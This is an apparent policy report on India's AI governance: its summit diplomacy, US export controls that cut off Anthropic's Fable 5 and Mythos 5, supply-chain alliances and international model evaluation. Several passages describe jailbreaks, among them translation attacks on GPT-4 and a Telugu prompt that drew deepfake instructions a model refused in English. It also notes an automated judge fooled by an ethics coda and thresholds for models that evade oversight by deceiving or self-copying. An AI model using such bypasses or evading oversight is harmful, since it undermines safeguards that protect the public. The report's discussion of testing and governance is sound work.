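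India did not join a narrower agreement at the same summit, in which ten countries and the EU backed plans for governments to test new frontier models together with the companies that build them. Endorsing the declaration required little of India, because the declaration created no task that anyone could check. The testing plan called for public bodies able to test models, and India did not yet have one.

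In December 2023 India hosted the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a group of governments that promotes responsible AI. IDSA's *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit* points out that China was not a member, which limited the reach of the group's norms. In their New Delhi declaration, GPAI's members listed misinformation, job losses, unfair and opaque systems, and threats to personal data and democratic values as concerns. They also asked for fairer access to computing and data, and made farming a priority. They did not give comparable attention to catastrophic harm, the main subject at the Bletchley summit six weeks earlier. India had therefore endorsed both agendas by the end of 2023, though people later treated them as rivals.

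### Seoul and Paris

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, India joined 26 other countries and the EU in a ministerial statement that is more specific about severe risks than anything else India has endorsed. Only ten countries and the EU had endorsed the leaders' declaration a day earlier, and *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, counts India among the notable absentees.

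The ministers agreed to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without adequate safeguards. Their two examples were a model that could meaningfully help someone outside government to obtain chemical or biological weapons, and one that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They wanted proposals ready before the next summit, in France. If governments had finished this work, they might have agreed, for instance, that a model crosses a threshold once it can break into a typical hospital network without human help, and that its developer must then take certain precautions.

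Sixteen companies, none of them Indian, separately made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. They pledged to test their models by attacking them, to protect model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

Modi and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, co-chaired the Paris summit in February 2025. India endorsed its statement along with 57 other countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The signatories' first priority was access to AI, and they also covered jobs, market concentration, energy use and human rights. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the companies' commitments, but they did not mention the Seoul thresholds, and the only specific risk they promised to keep working on was the risk to the integrity of information.

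Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris statement. According to Tejas Bharadwaj in the Carnegie India collection, Britain thought it did too little about global governance and national security, while the American vice-president warned that too much regulation would hold back innovation. It is hard to tell how much of the change in emphasis was due to India, because France had set the main themes in 2024 and ran the preparations. But the change was consistent with Modi's speech in Paris, which stressed open systems and access for developing countries.

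### The United Nations, BRICS and the G20

At the UN, India has mostly joined the consensus on AI. The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI without a vote in March 2024, calling for "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems. In August 2025 the Assembly set up two bodies, again without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise research for governments but do not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and other interested groups. Both deal only with non-military AI.

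Balaraman Ravindran, chair of the Guidelines committee, sits on the scientific panel. Its members serve in a personal capacity, so India has an informed voice there but no national vote. The first dialogue was due in Geneva in July 2026, and it is unclear what India proposed for it.

India has been more resistant on military AI. In December 2023 it was one of four countries to vote against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, which asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. India argued that the subject belonged in existing talks under a treaty on conventional weapons, where decisions require consensus. Seven weeks earlier, India had endorsed the warning of catastrophic harm at Bletchley.

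In July 2025 India and the other members of BRICS, a group of large developing countries that includes China and Russia, adopted a statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro. They called for the UN to lead, for respect for national sovereignty, and for wider access to the technology. India took over as the group's chair in 2026.

Modi made India's most ambitious proposal on AI safety at the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025. He called for a global compact that would include human oversight, safety by design, transparency, and a strict ban on using AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism. Three months later, India had the chance to include these principles in a declaration of its own.

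### The New Delhi summit

The AI Impact Summit of February 2026 was the first in the series to take place in a developing country. About 600,000 people attended, and companies announced more than $200 billion of investment, according to Singh and colleagues. India chose three themes: People, Planet and Progress. More than 100 countries took part in seven working groups, which Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) describes:

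- Human Capital: skills and changes in work
- Inclusion for Social Empowerment: systems that serve diverse communities
- Safe and Trusted AI: transparency, accountability and shared safeguards
- Science: AI in research, and cooperation between scientists
- Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency: systems that use fewer resources
- Democratizing AI Resources: access to the basic materials for building AI
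- AI for Economic Development and Social Good: spreading useful applications

The declaration appeared late on 21 February, a day later than expected, and by then the United States and China had endorsed it, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). That evening, News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that 88 countries and organisations had endorsed it. The full list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. It includes every G7 member, as well as Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine, but not Nigeria or South Africa, two of Africa's largest economies.

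The declaration has a short section for each working group. In the one for Safe and Trusted AI, the signatories recognised the importance of security, industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions, and policies that "enable innovation while promoting the public interest". They noted that it "remains important" to deepen their understanding of "potential security aspects", but did not promise to do so. The words "risk", "harm" and "human rights" do not appear in the declaration.

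The signatories recognised the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks for evaluating AI. They also looked forward to turning their aspirations into "concrete actions", but they set no deadline and gave nobody the job of checking progress. The declaration does not set up any global governance of AI, which probably explains why the United States could sign. Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, told the summit that Washington rejected such governance.

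The working group had "Safe" in its name, but its section of the declaration is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) shows that a draft EU officials circulated on 10 February, nine days before the leaders met, already contained the security paragraph in its final wording, so the change was not a last-minute concession. It is unclear who asked for it. Britain had renamed its safety institute a "security" institute a year earlier, and the United States had dropped "safety" from the name of its own, so India was following a trend among the countries that had started the summit series.

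The working group's other main product was a guidance note on AI governance, which 22 countries endorsed. It lists the issues that a national AI policy should cover and leaves the answers to each country. Ravindran chaired the group, with co-chairs from Brazil and Japan. In Singh and Ravindran's *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (2026), a Carnegie India podcast, he said he thought almost none of those countries would have supported a prescriptive document.

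### What the companies promised

Thirteen developers signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which Vaishnaw announced on 19 February. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, and four Indian developers: Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket. Ravindran said on the podcast that two companies had declined to sign, but did not name them.

The companies made two commitments. By the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, they will publish anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use their models. They will also improve how they evaluate models across languages and cultures. In *The Big Picture* (2026), The Asia Group, a consultancy, expects them to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima reporting framework, a voluntary scheme that grew out of the G7. The usage data should help governments understand AI's effects on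 jobs, skills and productivity, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*.

Ravindran defends the first commitment as a safety measure, arguing that governments cannot set policy for risks they do not measure. He also counts job losses as a safety issue, because he does not think AI is ready to take over whole jobs unsupervised. This is a fair argument about present harms. If the data showed that Indian clinics were using a general chatbot to choose drug doses, for example, the health ministry would know what to investigate first. But the data would show little about what a skilled attacker could do with a model, because the attacker is one user among hundreds of millions and has every reason to hide. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published such research before the summit, so for them the commitment mostly continued existing work.

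The promise on languages is newer. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first of its kind. It may also help with severe risks, because safeguards that developers train mainly in English can fail in other languages. In 2023, researchers at Brown University got past the safeguards of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, much more often when they translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu. A developer that tested whether its model refuses harmful requests in Santali or Odia might find similar gaps. But the reported terms do not require such tests, so a company could keep its promise by checking how well its model answers school questions in Hindi.

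Neither commitment covers dangerous capabilities, the security of model weights or when a company should hold back a model, all of which the companies had addressed in Seoul. The Seoul commitments remained in place, but India missed an opportunity to ask whether companies were keeping them. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that the largest AI companies had weakened important safety commitments as their models improved, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic came first in the institute's ranking with a C+.

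Ravindran said companies had not pushed back much on the New Delhi commitments, but acknowledged that the organisers had kept the guarantees they asked for "lightweight". He still thought it important that the major developers had publicly agreed to consider developing countries.

### What has been delivered since

IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* lists many documents and platforms that the summit produced, including texts on child safety, climate, skills and access to AI resources. Some were ready to use, though not the one most relevant to safety.

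The Trusted AI Commons is supposed to be an open repository of evaluation tools, benchmarks, methods for attacking models and ways of reducing bias. India would host a small secretariat, and an informal steering group would meet twice a year. UNICEF and 22 countries, including Britain, France, Japan and Brazil but not the United States, had endorsed the Commons by the end of February, according to *India AI Summit*, a commentary from the Centre for Public Policy Research in Kochi. The working group had earlier proposed an "AI Safety Commons" with much the same purpose, probably the same project under its original name.

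If Tanzania's health ministry wanted to buy a Swahili chatbot for rural clinics, it could take a medical benchmark from the Commons, have local nurses correct the questions, test the chatbot on them and reject it if it gave dangerous advice too often. This would help a ministry without AI specialists a great deal. An open repository is much less suitable for tests of severe risks, because a good test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon contains information too dangerous to post online, and developers can train their models on any public test.

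In June 2026, four months after the summit, the Commons had not yet opened. Ravindran said it would be announced soon and that his team was gathering material but had not received enough money to develop its own tools. For now, the team would only collect and publicise other people's work. The OECD had agreed to highlight the Commons' contents.

Progress was faster on the Global AI Impact Commons, a separate collection of successful AI projects that is now online. One entry describes Adalat AI, a tool for Indian courts that African courts are now trying out, and explains what another country would need to copy it. In the Carnegie India collection, Shruti Mittal and Nidhi Singh suggest adding projects that failed or hurt users. That would make the site more useful for safety, since a list of successes does little to help a ministry avoid repeating others' mistakes.

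Research institutes also launched a network on trustworthy AI for the Global South (developing countries), with support from the IndiaAI Mission, which does not control the network. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South* lists five initial projects, including multilingual benchmarks, a classification of gender-related harms, and evaluations of health information systems.

The companies still have time to publish their usage findings. Anthropic says it is working with three Indian organisations, Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI, on evaluations suited to local needs. For the rest, progress is hard to judge. The OECD runs the Hiroshima framework and publishes the reports it receives, and those that arrived by 1 September 2026 will feed into its next review, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. It is unclear whether any signatory has used the framework to report on the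 New Delhi commitments.

### Did India move the summits from safety to development?

The texts from Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi show what changed at each stage. The counts of "AI safety" come from Singh and colleagues.

| Point | Bletchley, November 2023 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's role | Participant | Co-chair | Host |
| Endorsements | 28 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund |
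| References to "AI safety" | 15 | 6 | None |
| Severe risk | Possible catastrophic harm, especially through cyberattacks and biotechnology; problems of control | None named | None named; "security aspects" in general |
| Present harm | Bias, loss of privacy, deceptive content | Threats to information, market concentration, effects on work and the environment | Demand for energy and natural resources |
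| Evaluation | Testing by developers; better methods and public expertise | No commitment | A voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks |
| Developers | A particularly strong responsibility for safety | A note of their earlier voluntary commitments | Recognition of voluntary measures led by industry |
| Access and development | Help for developing countries to build capacity | The first priority | The main aim of the whole text |
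| Follow-up | A research network and another summit in 2024 | Several later international meetings | "Concrete actions", with no date |

Governments had already dropped most of the substance on severe risks by the Paris summit, before India hosted. This included the warning of catastrophic harm, the duty on developers to test and the promise to build public expertise. The New Delhi text dropped what was left: the word "safety", the credit to the earlier summits, and the references to human rights and the integrity of information. It went slightly further than Paris on evaluation, because the Trusted AI Commons is meant to provide tests.

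India helped move the summits from safety to development, but other countries contributed too. France broadened the agenda, the American government turned against international rules, and Britain, which had started the series, began to talk about security. India co-chaired the summit at which the biggest change took place. A year later, it had more control over the agenda than any other country and chose not to put severe risks back on it.

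People who think the summits diluted safety can point to omissions as well as vocabulary. India had agreed in Seoul to work on thresholds for severe risk, and New Delhi was the second summit in a row that left this work unfinished. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, appeared about two weeks before the leaders met in New Delhi, but they did not refer to it in their declaration. An agreed threshold for hacking ability would have been useful within three months, when Indian regulators were warning banks about models that could find and exploit software flaws.

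Ravindran gives the best defence of India's choice. He argues that a country where AI could improve basic healthcare and schooling should not start the conversation with a "0.0001 percent existential risk". On this view, the earlier summits reflected rich countries' worries, and India brought in many more governments and drew attention to harms that matter to them, such as systems that fail in local languages. He estimated that over 60 per cent of the summit's events were about issues "such as access, safety, cross-border collaboration". Because that estimate includes access and cooperation, it doesn't show how many events were about safety. The 0.0001 per cent figure is rhetorical, and most experts would give a far higher one. In a 2023 survey of nearly 2,800 AI researchers, the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 per cent.

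The claim about countries is right. Three times as many countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration as had endorsed the Bletchley declaration, and India got the United States, China and Russia to agree to the same document. The claim about harms is true of the summit but not of its declaration. The working groups and side documents dealt with children, jobs and exclusion, but the declaration does not mention deepfakes, fraud, discrimination or privacy. One paragraph of the G20 declaration that India negotiated in 2023 covers more present harms than the whole New Delhi declaration.

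India could also have supported both agendas. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Indonesia and Brazil endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm and also covered bias and help for developing countries. A cyberattack on a payments network could do at least as much damage in Nairobi as in London. India may have calculated that the United States wouldn't sign a text with stronger language, and it could well have been right. If so, it gave up a warning that 28 countries had already accepted in exchange for a broader agreement that requires very little of its signatories.

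### A call for shared principles

Vaishnaw made a more demanding proposal in a speech on 23 October 2026 about the need for an AI law. He urged countries whose AI ecosystems rank among the world's top three or four to agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology. He also said human oversight should cover all AI systems and how people use them. EconoTimes reported no proposed text, forum or date for such an agreement.

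This differs from India's approach in February. A group of three or four could agree on much more specific rules than a group of 90, and it would cover nearly all the developers whose models pose severe risks. It would also exclude most of the developing countries that India had just claimed to speak for.

India's place in the group depends on which ranking is used. The Press Information Bureau says India ranks in the top three of Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which combines measures such as research, talent and investment. But Ravindran observed in June that only two countries, neither of them India, control the most capable models. The United States and China could reasonably ask what India would bring to an agreement on testing models that it does not build.

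India has already endorsed texts that contain much of what Vaishnaw asked for. The Bletchley signatories promised to develop evaluation metrics and tools for safety testing, and the ministers in Seoul promised to identify thresholds for severe risk. India could ask for that work to resume at the Geneva summit in 2027, where the companies' usage findings are also due. A useful first principle would be that developers test a model's hacking ability before release, with its safeguards switched off, and share the result with any government whose banks or power grids the model could attack.

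## How does dependence on American models and chips shape India's position?

India gets its most capable AI models, and nearly all its advanced AI chips, from American companies, so the US government can restrict its access to either. Indian companies can currently buy the chips legally without much trouble, but their access to the strongest models is less secure. In June 2026, a US order led to the sudden withdrawal of two of these models. India has since obtained a verbal assurance but, as far as is publicly known, no written guarantee.

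A ban on American chip exports would slow India's AI industry over several years, because chips already in a Mumbai data centre would keep running, though their owner might be unable to replace them. Losing access to a model could have faster effects. Most frontier models run on servers that their developers control, so a developer can switch off every customer within hours, and a ban could stop a bank's customer service the same day.

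### The rules on chips

In January 2025, the Biden administration's last month, the US Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Britain and Japan, could buy advanced chips almost freely, and China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could buy hardly any. India was in the middle tier with most of the world, and faced a national limit on chip purchases for 2025 to 2027.

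The department measured the limit in "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800. The national limit was 790 million, so India could have imported roughly

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

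An agreement with Washington could double the limit, and small orders did not count towards it. Large American cloud companies could apply for a separate authorisation, but could put no more than 7% of their AI computing in any one middle-tier country. Still, 50,000 is low for a country of India's size. The IndiaAI Mission alone now lists more than 38,000 GPUs, although some are weaker than an H100.

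The rule also required a licence to export the parameters of the most powerful closed models to India, but it did not restrict Indians' use of those models over the internet.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. No replacement that limits sales to India appears to be in force. Under the older rules, an Indian-owned company can generally import Nvidia's data centre chips without a licence, but a company headquartered in China needs one even for a data centre in India. In a joint statement on trade in February 2026, the Indian and American governments promised to increase trade in GPUs significantly.

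Price and delivery times are now the main obstacles for Indian buyers. But the Commerce Department could bring back a limit as quickly as it dropped the last one, and India's alternatives are poor. India's own GPU is still being planned, and the department has warned companies of the legal risks of using Huawei's AI chips.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

American restrictions on models came later and had more immediate effects. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, the model for finding software flaws that soon worried India's financial regulators. Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme to repair important software before attackers could exploit it. The first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic then released two successors built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had safeguards and was open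 to the public, while Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and went to far fewer customers.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

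The US government feared that users could get round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic obeyed the order but disagreed with it. The company had seen a demonstration in which the bypass technique uncovered a few minor flaws that were already known, and it said other public models could find them too, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic pauses foreign access to advanced AI models over US directive* (2026).

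Two weeks later the Commerce Department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, as Fortune (2026) reported. Business Standard reported that there were more than 100 of these partners, all American companies and institutions. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

The settlement leaves foreign customers exposed. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the American government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change. The problem extended beyond Anthropic, since OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

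The June order was an inconvenience for most Indians, because Anthropic's older models stayed available, but it was more serious for businesses that had built Fable 5 into their products. Suppose a software company in Bengaluru sold a tool that always used Anthropic's newest model to check code. The tool would have stopped working on 12 June until its engineers switched it to an older model, and they would then have had to check whether that model missed flaws that Fable 5 had caught. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for such connections, including automatic ones that their staff might not know about.

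### What India asked for and what it got

On 25 June, while the controls were still in force, S. Krishnan of MeitY said in Washington that India could not build a technology into public services if it might face "abrupt cutoffs", according to ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026). He came away with an "understanding" that access would not be an issue for trusted partners. ANI does not mention a written text, a definition of a trusted partner or a notice period. The first partners to regain access to Mythos 5, a day or two later, were all American.

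India also wanted Mythos for its own defence. On 3 July Krishnan said the government was talking to American officials about joining Project Glasswing to "stress-test" critical systems, according to Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). He estimated that existing models could handle 60–70% of the testing. Ten days later, he said CERT-In had set up a "war room", an isolated environment where staff used other models to find and fix flaws as a dry run for Mythos. IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) reported that these substitutes had 60–70% of Mythos's capabilities.

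Those two figures measure different things, and the first is more believable because much security work consists of finding well-known kinds of mistakes in large amounts of code, which an ordinary model can do. As for the second, nobody explained how to measure 60–70% of a model's capabilities. Even if the first figure is right, the remaining 30–40% of the work probably includes the hardest flaws to find, and an attacker with a better model could find them first.

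It is also unclear who in India already had access. Rediff's *Indian Firms Gain Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI For Cybersecurity* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said on 6 June, before the American order, that fewer than ten Indian organisations, some of them government agencies, had joined Project Glasswing. A month later Krishnan spoke as though the government were still waiting. Perhaps CERT-In was not among the agencies that had joined, or perhaps the June order interrupted their access. Neither Anthropic nor the government has named them.

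By early November CERT-In had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Officials said it would start slowly, because "the cure should not be worse than the problem", according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*. The agency is using limited data in an isolated environment. This caution is sensible, since an American company runs the model, and a list of unrepaired flaws in India's tax or payment systems would be extremely valuable to a foreign government. The terms are not public, so it is unclear whether the United States could end CERT-In's access without notice.

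On 5 November, CNA's *India flags Chinese-linked AI tools in hacking campaign against financial firms* (2026) reported that CERT-In had warned that hackers were already using publicly available AI tools to automate break-ins "at machine speed". Limits on the best American models may keep the most dangerous abilities from some criminals, but during those months they also kept those abilities from the agency that defends Indian banks.

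### Pax Silica

India has sought more secure access by joining Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The US State Department launched it in December 2025. India was not among the first signatories, as NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* noted, but it signed the founding declaration in February 2026, during the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The signatories affirmed the importance of reliable supply chains and trusted technology, but they took on no legal duties and received no right to buy anything.

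Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of the group, said at the signing that its members were saying no to "weaponised dependency", according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*. He probably meant dependence on China. Less than four months later, the American order cut off users in India and every other member country.

The group's second summit, where Krishnan asked for his assurance, also produced a statement on AI opportunity. India and 34 other countries signed it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains* (2026).

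On 15 November 2026, India and nine other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, which is more specific about what members should protect. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes two categories. Sensitive technologies include software, materials, know-how and manufacturing equipment whose theft could give a hostile country a military or economic advantage, and critical infrastructure includes ports, power networks and communications systems. The signatories also called for stronger enforcement of national policies that protect both. For India, this could mean doing more to stop American chips or software from reaching China through Indian companies.

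The signatories plan five working groups:

- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- the use of AI in major industries
- cooperation on the supply chain
- "safe harbours" and security hubs for supply chains (unrelated to safe harbour under India's IT Act)
- AI security and resilience

The last of these is the most relevant to safety, but its tasks are not yet public. Given the rest of the declaration, it may focus mostly on theft and sabotage. India could ask it to address sudden cutoffs too, and members could make Krishnan's "understanding" specific enough for banks to plan around. For example, they could agree that hospitals and banks already using a model may keep it for 30 days after a new restriction, unless the model itself is an immediate danger to them.

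So far India has gained little that it can enforce. The declaration gives it no automatic access to controlled technology and no investment (Makhana Mornings, *India’s new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip*, 2026). US funding is also uncertain. The State Department said in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of that Congress had approved or the department had spent (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026).

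### Many vendors, one government

The Reserve Bank of India was worried about reliance on a few AI suppliers well before the June order. In October 2024 Shaktikanta Das, then its governor, warned that if a few technology companies dominated the market, a failure at one could spread across the financial sector. Lalitagauri Kulkarni writes in Business Standard that the bank's *Financial Stability Report* has since identified AI as a new form of operational risk. Kulkarni, not the bank, adds that a single developer held the most advanced hacking capabilities.

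A bank may not notice how concentrated its suppliers are, because it usually deals with a software vendor and not with the model's developer. A common way to measure concentration is to square each supplier's market share and add up the results, so that 1 means a single supplier. Suppose ten banks of equal size buy AI assistants from ten different vendors. Each vendor has a tenth of the market, and the total is

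10 × 0.1² = 0.10

which looks very safe. But if seven vendors build on one model, two on a second and one on a third, concentration among models is

0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54

If all three developers are American, concentration measured by government is 1. Moving from Anthropic to OpenAI would protect a bank against a fault in Anthropic's model or a dispute between Anthropic and Washington, but not against a US restriction on frontier models in general.

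### What India can bargain with

India's best asset is its market. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, Helberg said the United States must make American-led systems "the global default". That would be difficult without India, which OpenAI's India head calls ChatGPT's largest market by weekly users. But many of these users pay nothing, so India matters more to the developers' future than to their current revenue.

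India's engineers give it another kind of influence. Foreign companies, many of them American, run more than 1,700 technology centres in India, and Indians receive about 70% of America's H-1B visas for skilled workers. The June order covered foreign nationals wherever they were, including Anthropic's employees. A long ban of this kind would stop an American bank's programmers in Hyderabad from using the same tools as their colleagues in New York, so the bank would have its own reasons to lobby against it.

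India also offers land and power for data centres. In October 2025 Google announced a $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam, and the 2026 budget gave foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on services they sell abroad from Indian data centres. Google can't move the hub once it is built, which makes the company more attentive to Indian regulators. But having a data centre in India does not give Indians a right to the models that run there.

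Washington gains diplomatically from having India in a coalition meant to reduce reliance on China. India also chairs BRICS this year, and its companies can use Chinese open-weight models, as Sarvam's customers already do. But the government would find a wholesale move to Chinese models hard to accept for security reasons, so threatening one gives India limited leverage.

India can put a good deal of pressure on American companies but much less on the American government. That matters because in June the company wanted to keep serving foreigners and the government stopped it.

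### Build at home or rely on allies?

The June order is the best argument for domestic capability. India lost access overnight even though it had joined the right coalition and done nothing to provoke the United States. A model on Indian servers, even a weaker one, would have kept working. European politicians drew the same lesson, and Sobhan reported that some called Washington's power a "kill switch". Indian engineers who can train large models would also be better at testing foreign ones.

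Full self-sufficiency is a long way off. Indian models train on American chips, so building them would still leave India dependent on the United States, although losing access to chips would do harm more slowly than losing access to models. The government's programme is also too small to match Mythos soon. For many purposes, India could protect itself more cheaply by keeping a good open-weight model on Indian servers, where no foreign government can switch it off. Someone would have to test the model first, because its safeguards may be weak or easy to remove.

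The first argument for relying on allies is speed. CERT-In obtained Mythos about four months after Krishnan announced the talks, far sooner than India could have built anything comparable. No country makes everything that AI needs, and even the United States depends on partners for chip manufacturing and machinery. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean acknowledges complaints that the group is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, but considers it well placed to coordinate its members. Membership also gives Krishnan regular meetings with the officials who decide who counts as a trusted partner.

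Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, a privilege India has not had, but British customers still lost access to the model on 12 June. Close allies of the United States can see a model early and perhaps regain access early, but they can't count on uninterrupted access.

India is right to pursue both access to American models and models that run in India, and it should use them for different work. It needs the strongest American models to find flaws in critical software, because weaker ones may not be good enough. Services that must never stop, such as payments or hospital records, need a fallback model that runs in India, but it doesn't have to be at the frontier.

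### Would India dare to require tests?

Dependence makes India less likely to insist on testing foreign models itself. If Parliament required an Indian body to measure every frontier model's hacking ability before its launch in India, the testers would need a version that does not refuse hacking requests, such as Mythos 5. For most of June, American law barred every foreign national from using Mythos 5. A developer that could not obey both governments would obey the American one and not launch the model in India.

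Political considerations also weigh against a testing law. India has spent months asking for reliable access, and officials will not want to give companies a reason to delay it. American officials could object to such a law in a planned Pax Silica working group on policies that favour innovation. In November, sources in the IT ministry (MeitY) told the Press Trust of India that regulators could be stricter in high-risk sectors, but "if MeitY gets tight, it affects everyone". They were commenting on a telecom regulator's draft that would require operators to report serious AI incidents.

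Testing a model before adopting it matters more for a country that can't easily change supplier. If a flaw turns up in a model that half of India's banks already use, they can't all replace it in a week. American reviews are unlikely to cover everything India needs to know, such as how well safeguards work in Tamil.

Developers can also no longer argue that governments should not see models early, because a June executive order set up a voluntary scheme that lets them give the American government access to a model for up to 30 days before it goes to trusted partners. This strengthens the case for making developers share existing test results with India, since the model would not have to leave the United States. India is more likely to get these results than a right to run the tests.

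The RBI could meanwhile impose a different test by requiring each bank to switch off its main AI model for a day, move its customers to a fallback model from another country or on the bank's own servers, and report how many answers were wrong and which services failed. The RBI would not need any American official's agreement, and the results would show which services need a frontier model.

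## What role could India play in international evaluation?

India could contribute most by testing how AI models behave in its languages and society. Other governments have already tested models in Telugu and Hindi without India, through an international network of public testing bodies. India was not on the network's official list of members in February 2026. It could also help test cyber risks, train foreign evaluators and share data on incidents, but each would need more preparation or consent from more people.

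### The network and who belongs to it

The American government's AI safety institute founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024 so that government testers could develop methods together. The plan came from the leaders' session of the Seoul summit that May, and India did not endorse that session's declaration. In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

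That announcement lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), dated 13 February, lists the same ten. It is unclear whether India has applied or joined since. NIST also expected the network's discussions to continue the following week at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, so India was about to host talks among the members as a non-member.

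India's delay in joining the network may be partly because the IndiaAI Safety Institute, which is meant to represent it there, has few resources. But Kenya is a member, and it also has no frontier developer or large testing budget.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes cannot require developers to do anything. Its members mostly compare methods, and their joint tests are the clearest result so far. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* records that the United States, Britain and Singapore led a pilot before the first meeting. According to Korea AISI, South Korea's safety institute, the pilot tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. The institute reported that testing in several languages was feasible but that the countries needed to align their methods.

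### Telugu and Hindi, tested from abroad

The second test was the first to examine safeguards in an Indian language, Telugu. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore led nine participants in testing two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards). Canada's institute ran the Telugu tests, for which one native speaker corrected the machine translations and graded the answers.

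Across languages, human graders found an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were usually a little worse than in English, and all were within about 10–15% of it. On privacy, though, one model scored about 14% lower in English than in its best other language. Both models were weakest against jailbreaking.

The Telugu results are hard to express as a percentage. One model replied in English to more than three-quarters of the Telugu prompts, and both models sometimes mixed languages or wrote about something else. The grader marked many answers harmless only because they had nothing to do with the question. A later model that understands Telugu well could give a relevant and harmful answer to the same prompt.

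The models also sometimes treated the same request differently in the two languages. Both refused when asked in English for ways to use a brand's spokesperson in a deepfake advertisement without permission, but one gave a step-by-step answer when asked in Telugu. Another language model, which the testers used as an automated judge, accepted this answer because it ended with a short section on ethics. Human and automated grades disagreed on 15.0% of the Telugu answers, more than in any other language except Japanese.

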